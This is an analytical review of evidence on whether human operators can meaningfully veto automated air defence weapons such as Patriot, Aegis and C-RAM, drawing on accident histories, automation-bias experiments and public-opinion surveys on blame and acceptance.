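Hawley traces the trust to the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched Patriot to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. This trust grew from the Army's belief that Patriot had succeeded. How many Scuds it hit is disputed, and he does not try to settle the question. He writes that self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode. Uneventful shifts had the same effect, because crews have little reason to check a system that always seems to be right.

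In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about this, but it did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then reduced both its crews' experience and their training. After the shootdowns of 2003 he gave the paper to the Army's investigators, and by his own recollection, one of their technical specialists told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". He admits that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make far better than how many or when. A commander deciding whether to risk the automatic mode also needs to know how many errors to expect.

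### What real supervision would take

Hawley calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". His remedy begins with crews accepting that the machine can be wrong and learning from experience when to trust it. They need hands-on training with "tough cases" to do this. Before 2003, training concentrated on rote drills, and completing them became the measure of a soldier's readiness. Crews also need to stay in the job long enough to become good at it, but the Army's routine personnel practices prevent this.

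His other condition is that designers test prototypes with experienced operators early enough to act on what they learn. The Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most of the serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when little can be changed.

After 2003, the Army added oversight of engagement decisions, included similar incidents in training, and taught trainees to question the computer's classification of a track. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the courses were not much longer, and crews testing new Patriot software still made the same kinds of errors, especially when a test departed from its script. This is the most useful observation in his account because no enemy was attacking and the crews knew they were being tested, but it would be more useful if he had said how often the errors occurred.

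Hawley thinks a high level of automation is plainly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that operators who trust it too little can interfere with it. But he is no longer sure what training would adequately prepare operators to supervise such a system. His doubt is a problem for anyone who hopes that better training can turn a nominal veto into a real one.

### The Army's approach and the Navy's

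If trust comes partly from training and orders, crews in two services might trust similar weapons to different degrees. CSET tested this idea by comparing the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, and concluded that the Army had relied more on the machine's decisions and the Navy more on people's.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and Army training rewarded quick reactions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible on the contact.

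The same passage of the manual makes the contrast less flattering to the Navy, because it adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors therefore learned both to doubt the equipment and to treat a missing reply as a sign of hostility. This scepticism does not protect a friendly aircraft whose reply fails to get through. The Gettysburg's crew made much the same inference in 2024, although there is no evidence that they learned it from the 33-year-old manual.

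CSET relied on manuals, earlier research and accident inquiries, and reported no new observations of crews. Its comparison is good evidence of what the two services told people to do, but weaker evidence that those instructions caused the difference in behaviour, because the jobs differ too. Patriot crews face ballistic missiles that arrive with very little warning, and a battery can lose contact with headquarters, as one did in 2003. A cruiser has a larger team and its captain aboard. The accidents don't show which approach is safer, since both services have shot down aircraft by mistake and nobody has published how many mistakes their crews prevented. CSET concludes that neither approach is fail-safe.

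*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation. It examines some of the same accidents, including the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, and blames the way armed forces buy and develop software. It also discusses an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that any crew would leave the computer running for so long. On this account, a better culture among the Army's crews would not have helped, because the problem was poor contact between the crews and the programmers.

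The two explanations are compatible, and the early trials with operators that Hawley requested would help with both. But CSET's explanation implies that new money should go first to training crews to refuse, while the one in *Machine Failing* implies that it should go first to finding out how crews actually use the system.

### Twenty-eight systems on paper

Bode and Watts chose breadth over depth and catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems such as Phalanx, 11 that defend a wider area, such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and six built to stop ballistic missiles. They chose systems from the leading developers of autonomous weapons, covering the period since the 1970s. They deliberately included some that campaigners had considered harmless and some that had shot down airliners.

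Each entry describes the system's history, users, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Because nobody publishes a measure of human control, Bode and Watts used two substitutes: the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing India's ballistic missile defence have described it as so automated that a human might be needed only to abort an interception.

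Bode and Watts conclude from this that designers have handed tasks to machines upgrade by upgrade, leaving operators with a role that is small but very hard to perform. Bode (2025) adds in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that operators tend to have either too little or too much to do, and may not understand the system well enough to notice when it misbehaves. Her account agrees closely with Hawley's, though partly because she draws on his work.

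A system's response time is a doubtful proxy for human control. It measures how fast the machine can fire, while the time a person has to decide depends mostly on how far away the radar detects the threat and how fast the threat flies. A faster machine can even leave the person more time. If a system needs six seconds to prepare a shot instead of ten, its crew could use the other four to decide, provided commanders let them.

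Upgrades do not always reduce what an operator can do. Bode and Watts themselves report a claim by the manufacturer of the French Crotale that a newer infrared camera lets the crew see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which the system's radar cannot show. If the claim is true, the upgrade made a veto over slow targets more useful.

Most of the catalogue comes from manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. Bode and Watts had not watched the systems in use, and they warn that their entries are indicative, not definite. Rules of engagement are usually secret, and a weapon with an automatic mode may seldom operate in it. Manufacturers' descriptions can also change. Bode gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone whose maker had advertised autonomous as well as manual modes. After a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to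 attack without human supervision, the company insisted that an operator fully performed its missions. A catalogue entry for the drone would therefore depend on which of the company's descriptions the researcher used.

### Whether practice lowered the standard

Bode and Watts draw on the catalogue to argue that decades of building and operating these systems have created an unspoken norm, under which states accept a smaller human role in decisions to shoot as appropriate. They fear that this norm undercuts the effort in Geneva to agree on a higher standard. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) develops the argument that existing weapons have already shaped how states think about human control.

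Phalanx entered service in 1980 and the Geneva talks began in 2014, so the order of events fits the claim that automation lowered the accepted standard of human control. But showing that the standard fell requires knowing what officials accepted earlier, which a catalogue of weapons does not record. Bode and Watts contrast modern crews with the naval gunners of the Second World War, who tracked aircraft by hand but did not face supersonic missiles. Nobody knows whether their admirals would have insisted on the same control over a weapon that had to stop such a missile. Faster missiles could also have caused both changes, leading engineers to automate and officials to accept automation.

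The argument is sometimes nearly circular. Bode writes that patterns of use "define the substance" of the norm. If so, describing the patterns is the same as describing the norm, and it makes no sense to ask whether one caused the other. The causal claim needs separate evidence of what people consider acceptable, such as a weapon they refuse to use or an argument they make in a negotiation.

Bode and Watts offer one good sign of this kind. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to fall within the bounds of meaningful human control. If even the weapons' natural critics accept an override that may last seconds, habit could well be the reason. However, the campaign gave other reasons: the weapons operate within tight limits, fire at munitions and not people, and allow an override. Those reasons might persuade someone who had never heard of Phalanx.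 The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defences is another possible sign, though its drafters put the lower standard in writing, so the standard was not lowered silently.

Two changes in US practice do not fit a general drift towards less control. The US Navy added a break for human intervention to Aegis, and after 2003 the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence.

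A better test would compare what states said in Geneva before and after they bought automatic defences, and would include states that never bought any. Statements by delegates citing Phalanx as a reason to accept a weaker rule would be even more direct evidence. Without such evidence, the claim is a plausible hypothesis. Bode's more recent wording, that the choice to automate air defences "appears to accept a reduced role of humans" in particular uses of force, is easier to defend.

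### C-RAM guns and the arrival of drones

At an airbase the operator's check matters more, because friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace. C-RAM's guns take their tracks from a command system linked to several radars. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for such defences, says that a gun fires 75 rounds a second and uses about 300 in an average engagement. An average burst therefore lasts about four seconds, and an operator who realises the mistake only when the gun starts has less than that to cut it short.

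Published studies of C-RAM crews at work are hard to find. The best public evidence is testimony from DiNapoli's former operator and the programme's director, who mentioned automatic aborts. It suggests that the machine provided at least part of the protection for aircraft, but does not show how often an operator refused a shot that the machine would have allowed.

That protection was easier to provide when the only targets were rockets and mortar rounds, because no helicopter follows their curved paths. In June 2021 a C-RAM gun at Al Asad Air Base in Iraq became the first to destroy an enemy drone, according to CENTCOM's *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission*. The trade publication Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack* reported that the guns defended the US embassy in Baghdad against drones in 2026. A drone can fly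 level and turn like a light aircraft, so its path is a less reliable way to identify it.

A drone also tends to be slow. If it flies at 50 m/s and the radar detects it 5 km away, it takes 64 seconds to come within 1,800 metres, the distance used earlier for the gun's shells. Even after ten seconds of tracking, the crew has almost a minute, enough to call the control tower. A veto that is nominal against mortar rounds could therefore be real against a single drone, even at the same gun. Twenty drones arriving together would remove most of that advantage.

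### Drone swarms, the Red Sea and Ukraine

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the American general responsible for joint missile defence, is worried about swarms. In August 2025 he told a conference in Alabama that he wanted future systems to identify a threat and "auto-select the right interceptor", and that the military would push the boundaries "because we have to". Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* took this to mean defences trusted to destroy drones without human involvement. The phrase about acting first comes from the headline. The general's quoted words are more modest, since a computer can choose the interceptor and still wait for somebody to approve the launch, as Patriot does in semi-automatic mode. He also considered extra sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomy. His remarks are a commander's opinion about what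 he will need and contain no evidence about how crews perform now.

The US Navy faced actual attacks in the Red Sea, but most of what the public knows about the fighting comes from officers and officials. Vice Admiral Cooper gave his estimate of how long captains get to decide in a television interview. The estimate indicates that captains were making such decisions themselves, at least against ballistic missiles. According to US officials, the destroyer Gravely used Phalanx in January 2024 to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. Only a few seconds can have remained, so either the gun was in automatic mode or somebody approved the shot almost at once. Counts of successful interceptions do not distinguish between these possibilities, and they omit every track that a captain looked at and decided not to shoot.

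An opinion article in The Cipher Brief discusses what happens in Ukraine when human approval is "preserved in name" but people no longer have time to make it meaningful. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets, but the article warns that tired analysts may approve whatever the program recommends. It does not report how often they reject a recommendation.

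The volume alone does not prove that the analysts have stopped checking. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, which would overwhelm a single analyst, but ten analysts on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes for each. Avengers selects targets to attack, so an analyst who needs longer usually delays a strike rather than leaving a city exposed to an incoming missile.

On defence, the article takes the opposite position. It describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy Russian drones without human approval of each interception, and argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. This is close to the case for acknowledged autonomy, and so is its advice that officials should record, for each kind of mission, what role the human has and what they give up by choosing it. The article gives no casualty figures to support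 its claim about deaths, which is plausible for a swarm over a city but would be less so if friendly aircraft were also flying there.

### No crews to compare with

Researchers usually have to wait for a failure before they can study these systems. The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* describes how Bode relies on informal conversations and public documents because she cannot observe military exercises directly, especially in Russia and China. She found that major failures often made people more willing to talk, so her evidence is tilted towards failures, as accident reports are. For systems that have not failed in public, researchers depend heavily on the people who sell or command them, who may overstate how well the crew or the machine performs.

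Even complete access to one battery would not show what a veto adds, because measuring that requires comparing crews who have a veto with similar crews who do not, facing the same threats. The Army's changes after 2003 might have allowed a rough comparison of Patriot before and after. But the Air Force restricted the batteries at about the same time, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, which left no later firings to compare.

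Software trials offer a better chance because testers know which tracks are false and can show the same ones to different crews. An army could publish the results without disclosing its rules of engagement or the criteria that trigger a shot.

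## Laboratory experiments on people who approve or override machines

Laboratory experiments can count how many of a machine's mistakes people catch and how many of its correct recommendations they reject. These correspond roughly to $h$ and $f$ in the break-even model. But most experiments measure how people respond to advice, which is not quite the same as approving or stopping a weapon.

### Choosing a Tomahawk from a ranked list

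The US Navy once planned a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and expected that a single strike might involve 128 of them. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target. Sixty-four engineering students worked from a printed table of missiles and targets and circled their choice. Classmates timed them with stopwatches, but Cummings and Guerlain describe no deadline.

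Each student did one trial without advice and one in which the computer used symbols to rank three possible missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer could not take into account a piece of intelligence they had.

The ranking made students significantly faster, but their answers were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024) but took no longer, which suggests that many did not stop to weigh the ranking against the intelligence. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of bad advice, because the students who received it also had an extra fact to consider, which might have made their task harder even without a computer.

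Cummings and Guerlain used a ten-level scale of automation on which level 5 is an approval step and level 6 is a "restricted time to veto". Their experiment compared a recommendation with no recommendation at the lower end of the scale, and did not test levels 5 or 6. They warned that at those two levels, an operator who had not compared the missiles personally might accept the computer's choice whether or not it was correct. They let the next prototype list the missiles that could reach the target, but not recommend one.

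### Wrong actions and failures to act

Psychologists divide the errors that come from automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment in which 40 people watched gauges and did a tracking task with a computer's help. Thirty-nine of them followed the computer's incorrect instructions, although there were signs that the instructions were wrong and people could have checked them.

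When an operator must approve each shot, a bad shot is an error of commission, because the operator has to press the button. With an override, the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes, so a distracted or slow operator can let a bad shot through without believing the computer. Experiments on following advice are therefore better evidence about approval than about overrides. They probably overstate how many bad shots an override would stop, since they leave out lapses of attention.

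Overriding a machine may also feel different from approving its actions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. If operators judge themselves the same way, failing to stop a shot will trouble them less than ordering it, and the override will be more of a moral buffer than the approval step. Testing this would require giving similar crews each control in turn, and no published experiment seems to have done this with a weapon.

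### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say from memory which it contained. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could keep or change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. They could take as long as they liked.

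The robot's opinions were random, so it was wrong about half the time. Participants did not know this, though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment did so in 67.3 per cent. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for initial answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

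Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The term fits the result, since the advice was worthless, but it makes the participants' behaviour sound more foolish than it was. They could check the robot only against a fading memory, nobody told them how often it had been right, and most of them thought it was intelligent. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident to begin with. An operator whose display shows only the computer's label is in a similar position and would probably defer for similar reasons.

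Deferring to the machine can also be the right policy. Suppose an operator ignores the machine and correctly identifies 72 per cent of real targets and 72 per cent of false ones. They would stop 72 per cent of bad shots but also refuse 28 per cent of good ones. If both errors do equal harm, then under the break-even model this veto helps only when more than 28 per cent of the nominated targets are false. With a weapon that is right 99 times in 100, people would be safer if this operator always approved.

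Participants in both experiments were less willing to change their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Advice to hold fire therefore persuaded them more easily than advice to fire. If air defence crews behaved the same way, friendly aircraft would be somewhat safer, but crews would be more likely to believe a computer that wrongly labelled a missile as friendly.

### Seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft

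The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden military aircraft as friendly or enemy by its shape. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The time limit was close to the 9 to 15 seconds that captains reportedly get in the Red Sea, but it applied only to the first identification, not to the response to the advice.

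Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

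But changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, because the advice was often right. In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one described as having "undergone extensive testing". The experiment therefore shows how willing the public is to take an AI's advice, but it is weak evidence of how a competent operator would respond to a bad recommendation.

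### Cadets and other trained people

Kahn and colleagues later found that military personnel differed from the public at this task, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same experiment, and Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

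In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include some in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

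It is harder to say how often cadets rejected good advice. The paper puts this at 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as for the public, and describes these trials as ones in which the AI had contradicted the person's first answer. But the count seems to include every trial with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 such trials, and the paper reports 516. If so, many of the cadets who supposedly rejected correct advice had already given the right answer and kept it. The 44.4 per cent should therefore not be used as an estimate of how many real threats a veto would let through.

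The study also cannot show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a single American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken part three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the public's 52 per cent, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. Still, of these experiments, the study provides the best evidence that results from the public may overstate how readily soldiers follow a mistaken machine.

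Evidence from other fields supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who are paid by the task and gain little from checking the advice carefully. A missile crew has much more reason to check carefully, but that motivation does not give it any information to check the advice against.

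Experiments at the University of New South Wales in Canberra also suggest that being able to check a machine's advice matters. In 2024, researchers asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without help from software that interprets images. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the software made no significant difference in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. Few missile crews can see their target, so this result may apply more to a soldier with a rifle than to an operator at a Patriot console.

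### What time pressure does

Many researchers expect people to rely more on a machine when they are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

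The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but it also led them to replace correct estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved their estimates closer to the AI's. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

A decision to fire is yes or no, so an error in it cannot be larger or smaller. But if hurried operators give the computer's label more weight, some will approve shots they would otherwise have refused. Earlier research does not settle how common this would be. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. The effect of time pressure may depend on whether following the machine is quicker than using one's own judgement.

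### Changes that might strengthen a veto

Designers could give operators the evidence instead of telling them what to do, as Cummings and Guerlain did after their experiment. They cite a 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. The study recommended that displays show the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In missile defence, the drawback is that operators may take longer to decide, as the students did without a recommendation, so this approach suits defence against a helicopter minutes away better than defence against a mortar round.

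Requiring people to justify their decisions has also worked. Cummings describes an experiment from 2000 in which participants who had to explain their strategies and results in a computerised flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission and did better overall. An operator cannot write an explanation in five seconds, but knowing that a review will follow might have some of the same effect. Reviewers would have to ask about approvals as well as refusals, or operators would learn that approving is easier to defend.

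Adding a second approver could have the opposite effect. Cummings cites research showing that people take less responsibility for a task when they share it, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. She adds that nobody knows how well this applies to moral responsibility when a computer is involved. A second person with separate information, such as an air traffic controller, might still be worth including, but two people looking at the same display might each rely on the other.

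Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. If one button approves a shot but refusing it requires opening a menu or calling headquarters, the interface discourages refusal. A refuse button takes little work to add, though it would not help an operator who cannot tell which shots to refuse.

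Information about a machine's reliability also changes people's behaviour. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but both advisers were wrong equally often, so the label made cadets follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. Certifying a weapon could therefore weaken the crew's veto over it, especially in conditions that the tests did not cover. Naming those conditions on the display might help, but the experiment did not test that.

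Making the machine seem less human has had little effect on how often people defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues compared a talking humanoid robot with a plain machine that gave its opinions in a text box. People reversed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time when the humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1 per cent of the time when the plain machine did.

Evidence on whether training reduces automation bias is mixed. Cummings cites one study in which it did and another that conflicts with it. None of these experiments measured whether slipping known false targets into an operator's work improves vigilance, but a review cited by Kahn and colleagues offers some indirect support for the idea. It found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. False targets would give crews regular experience of the computer being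 wrong, though they might also make crews refuse more real threats.

### Trained crews with a few seconds

No published experiment appears to have tested trained crews who have a few seconds to veto a defensive weapon and who see false targets as rarely as they would in service. The experiment with cadets comes closest, but they spent their seven or ten seconds identifying an aircraft before they received the AI's advice. At a missile battery, the operator usually sees the computer's label first. The operator may therefore never form an independent opinion that the label could contradict, and could be easier to mislead than the cadets were.

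Errors were also unusually common in these experiments, with the advice wrong about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments. Crews who have seen a weapon classify hundreds of tracks correctly would probably trust it more, which fits Hawley's observation that uneventful shifts made Patriot crews complacent. Training might make crews less trusting, but the fear of being hit could push them towards approving a shot, whereas the students and cadets were in no danger if they refused one.

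Approving shots can also interfere with a crew's other work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while finding and attacking targets. They did everything themselves in one version, released the weapon at a target the computer had chosen in another, and left the whole attack to the computer in a third. The pilots flew least accurately when they did everything themselves, but accuracy also differed significantly between the two automated versions. Experiments that give people only one task can't measure this kind of effect.

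An experiment on missile crews should compare an approval step, an override and no veto, using the same tracks and decision windows of, say, 5, 15 and 60 seconds. It would have to be large, because estimating $h$ to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 false tracks for each combination of control and window. If one track in 100 is false, that means 10,000 tracks per combination, or 200 for each of 50 crews. If half are false, 200 tracks per combination are enough. That may be why experimenters make their machines so unreliable, but a crew for whom half the tracks are false has little in common with one that sees two false tracks in 200.

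## Surveys and wargames: blame, public acceptance and deterrence

Both sides of the dispute make claims about whom outsiders would blame for a bad shot, whether the public would accept a battery that fires by itself, and whether an enemy would be more willing to attack it. Experiments on operators cannot test these claims because they end when the operator decides, but researchers have studied similar reactions with surveys and wargames. Most of the surveys concern drones that attack people on the ground, so their results need some adjusting before they apply to a gun that shoots at rockets.

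### Whether an operator draws the blame

Critics of the nominal veto predict that the operator will take blame that would otherwise go to designers and commanders. Testing this requires measuring both whether people blame the operator more and whether they blame designers or commanders less.

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public, varying how much control the human and the machine each had. When a drone's mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed its operator less the more autonomous the drone was.

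So the public does not simply blame whoever is at the console. But people in these experiments learn from the researchers how the human and the machine divided the work. After a real accident they learn it from officials, and a government that has always said a human approves every shot has already implied that the operator was in control. Elish's moral crumple zone depends on people misunderstanding how much control the operator had. Researchers could test for this by telling one group only that an operator approved the shot, and telling another that the operator also had three seconds to decide and a display showing only the computer's label.

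People who blame the operator less do not necessarily blame designers and commanders more, since they may just blame everyone less. A civilian study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), offers some evidence on how blame shifts between people. In its experiments, an AI system and its human user contributed to a harmful outcome. When the researchers added the system's developer to the story, participants rated the user's part in the harm lower. The drop was significant when the AI had a medium degree of agency and smaller when it had little. Ratings of the AI barely changed.

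This supports one proposal from those who favour acknowledged autonomy, which is to name the manufacturer and the officials who accepted its tests. Drawing attention to them may take some of the blame off the crew. The critics predict that a visible operator reduces the blame placed on designers. The experiment did not test this directly, because it did not add an operator to a story that already included a developer. The prediction is still plausible, because the added person affected only how participants judged the other human.

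The participants also judged the developer about as harshly for ignoring the results of safety evaluations as for never running them. If the public judges a weapon's manufacturer the same way, it will not give the company credit for running tests and then ignoring the results. But the public may also miss differences that matter to an inquiry, such as whether anyone knew about a fault before the battery fired.

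People may also judge each party's blame separately instead of dividing up a fixed amount. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports experiments on harm caused by algorithms. People's blame of a system's developer was more closely related to whether they thought the system's behaviour was unfair, while their blame of its user was more closely related to how harmful they thought that behaviour was. A missile that destroys an airliner does enormous harm, so the operator might attract a great deal of blame whatever people thought of the designers. This is a guess based on a civilian study, but it is a reason to measure blame for each party separately instead of asking respondents to divide 100 points between them.

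Research on cars is a looser comparison. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Humans can still be held partly responsible even at high levels of automation. In a study by Li and colleagues, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did.

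Supporters of acknowledged autonomy would hope for the same results at a missile battery. But a car crash usually happens in public and a court can demand the vehicle's records, whereas a mistaken shot happens in a conflict and the armed force that fired it often controls the evidence. Surveys also record how people feel after reading a short story, and those feelings may have little influence on a navy deciding whom to punish. In the real accidents, who died and who investigated seemed to matter at least as much as how much control the operator had.

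### What nine countries think of an automatic defence

Opinion polls seem to show strong support for a human role in decisions to use lethal force. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a poll of 1,976 US adults, 79 per cent agreed that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Rocco describes in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, 75 per cent wanted meaningful human judgement in such decisions.

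Neither statement includes the possibility that waiting for a human might lead to deaths. Shooting down a rocket normally kills nobody, so a person could agree with both statements and still want the base's guns to fire automatically.

A larger survey included a direct question about a defensive system. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos polled them online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each set the machine's role increased from one use to the next.

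Respondents in every country gave the lowest average rating to the most automated lethal use, a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The table shows the average ratings for the three lethal uses in four of the countries, and agreement with a general principle, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
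| AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| Agreement that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human controls it | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 |

From the second row to the third, the average falls by 0.5 to 0.65 points in Britain, Germany and France, and by about 0.3 in Italy. People within each country disagreed widely, so the drop in the first three is only about a third of a standard deviation. Britain was the only one of the nine countries where the automatic defence scored below 4, the middle of the scale.

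The missing human cannot explain the whole fall, because the two rows also describe different tasks. One system proposes attacks and the other carries out a defence. "Enemy units" would also include soldiers, and someone who dislikes the idea of a machine killing soldiers may not mind it destroying a mortar round. Many respondents also did not feel able to judge. About a quarter of those in Britain, Germany and Italy, and about a third in France, gave the automatic defence no rating.

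The last two rows are hard to reconcile. People agreed almost completely that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet on average they were close to neutral about a machine that does so in defence. Perhaps the term "defence system" sounded less threatening than the wording of the principle, or perhaps people agree readily with a principle when nobody mentions its drawbacks.

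Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes went with support. They measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy with three statements, including the one in the table. This opposition was almost unrelated to support across all six uses, with a standardised coefficient of −0.02, though the coefficient was −0.17 for the automatic defence alone. The belief that AI benefits society predicted support for the automatic defence far better, with a coefficient of 0.74. These correlations come from a single survey and do not show that one attitude causes the other.

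On this evidence, a government that openly described its ships' guns as automatic would face a divided public rather than a hostile one. The survey included no question about a defence in which a person approves every shot but has no time to check any of them, so it does not show whether people would prefer that to full automation.

### How many mistakes people will accept to keep a human

The experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* comes closer, because it weighed human control against the risk of error. In June 2022, 999 Americans read a story about a UN-mandated force fighting insurgents in Nigeria. In the story, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use one of two drones. A remote pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program chooses it for the other. Respondents said which drone they preferred.

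Among respondents given no information about risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The researchers told other groups how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. Apart from the first, the approximate percentages below are calculated from the article's odds ratios and ignore any adjustment for differences between respondents.

| What respondents learned about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
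|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The two drones are equally risky | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | about 60% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | about 65% |

In the second row, nearly nine in ten people want a pilot even though the pilot makes the strike no more accurate. In the break-even model, this suggests that most people give human control a positive value $V$ that does not depend on what the human decides. It is the best evidence in these surveys that the public wants a human step even where that step does not improve the result.

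The third row shows how limited that value is. Most people chose the machine when the human made mistakes only modestly more likely. A government defending a weak veto could expect public sympathy while people believe the veto does no harm, but might lose it once they learned that requiring approval lets rockets through. About a third of respondents apparently chose the pilot even when the risk was much higher, so some people seem to favour human control on principle.

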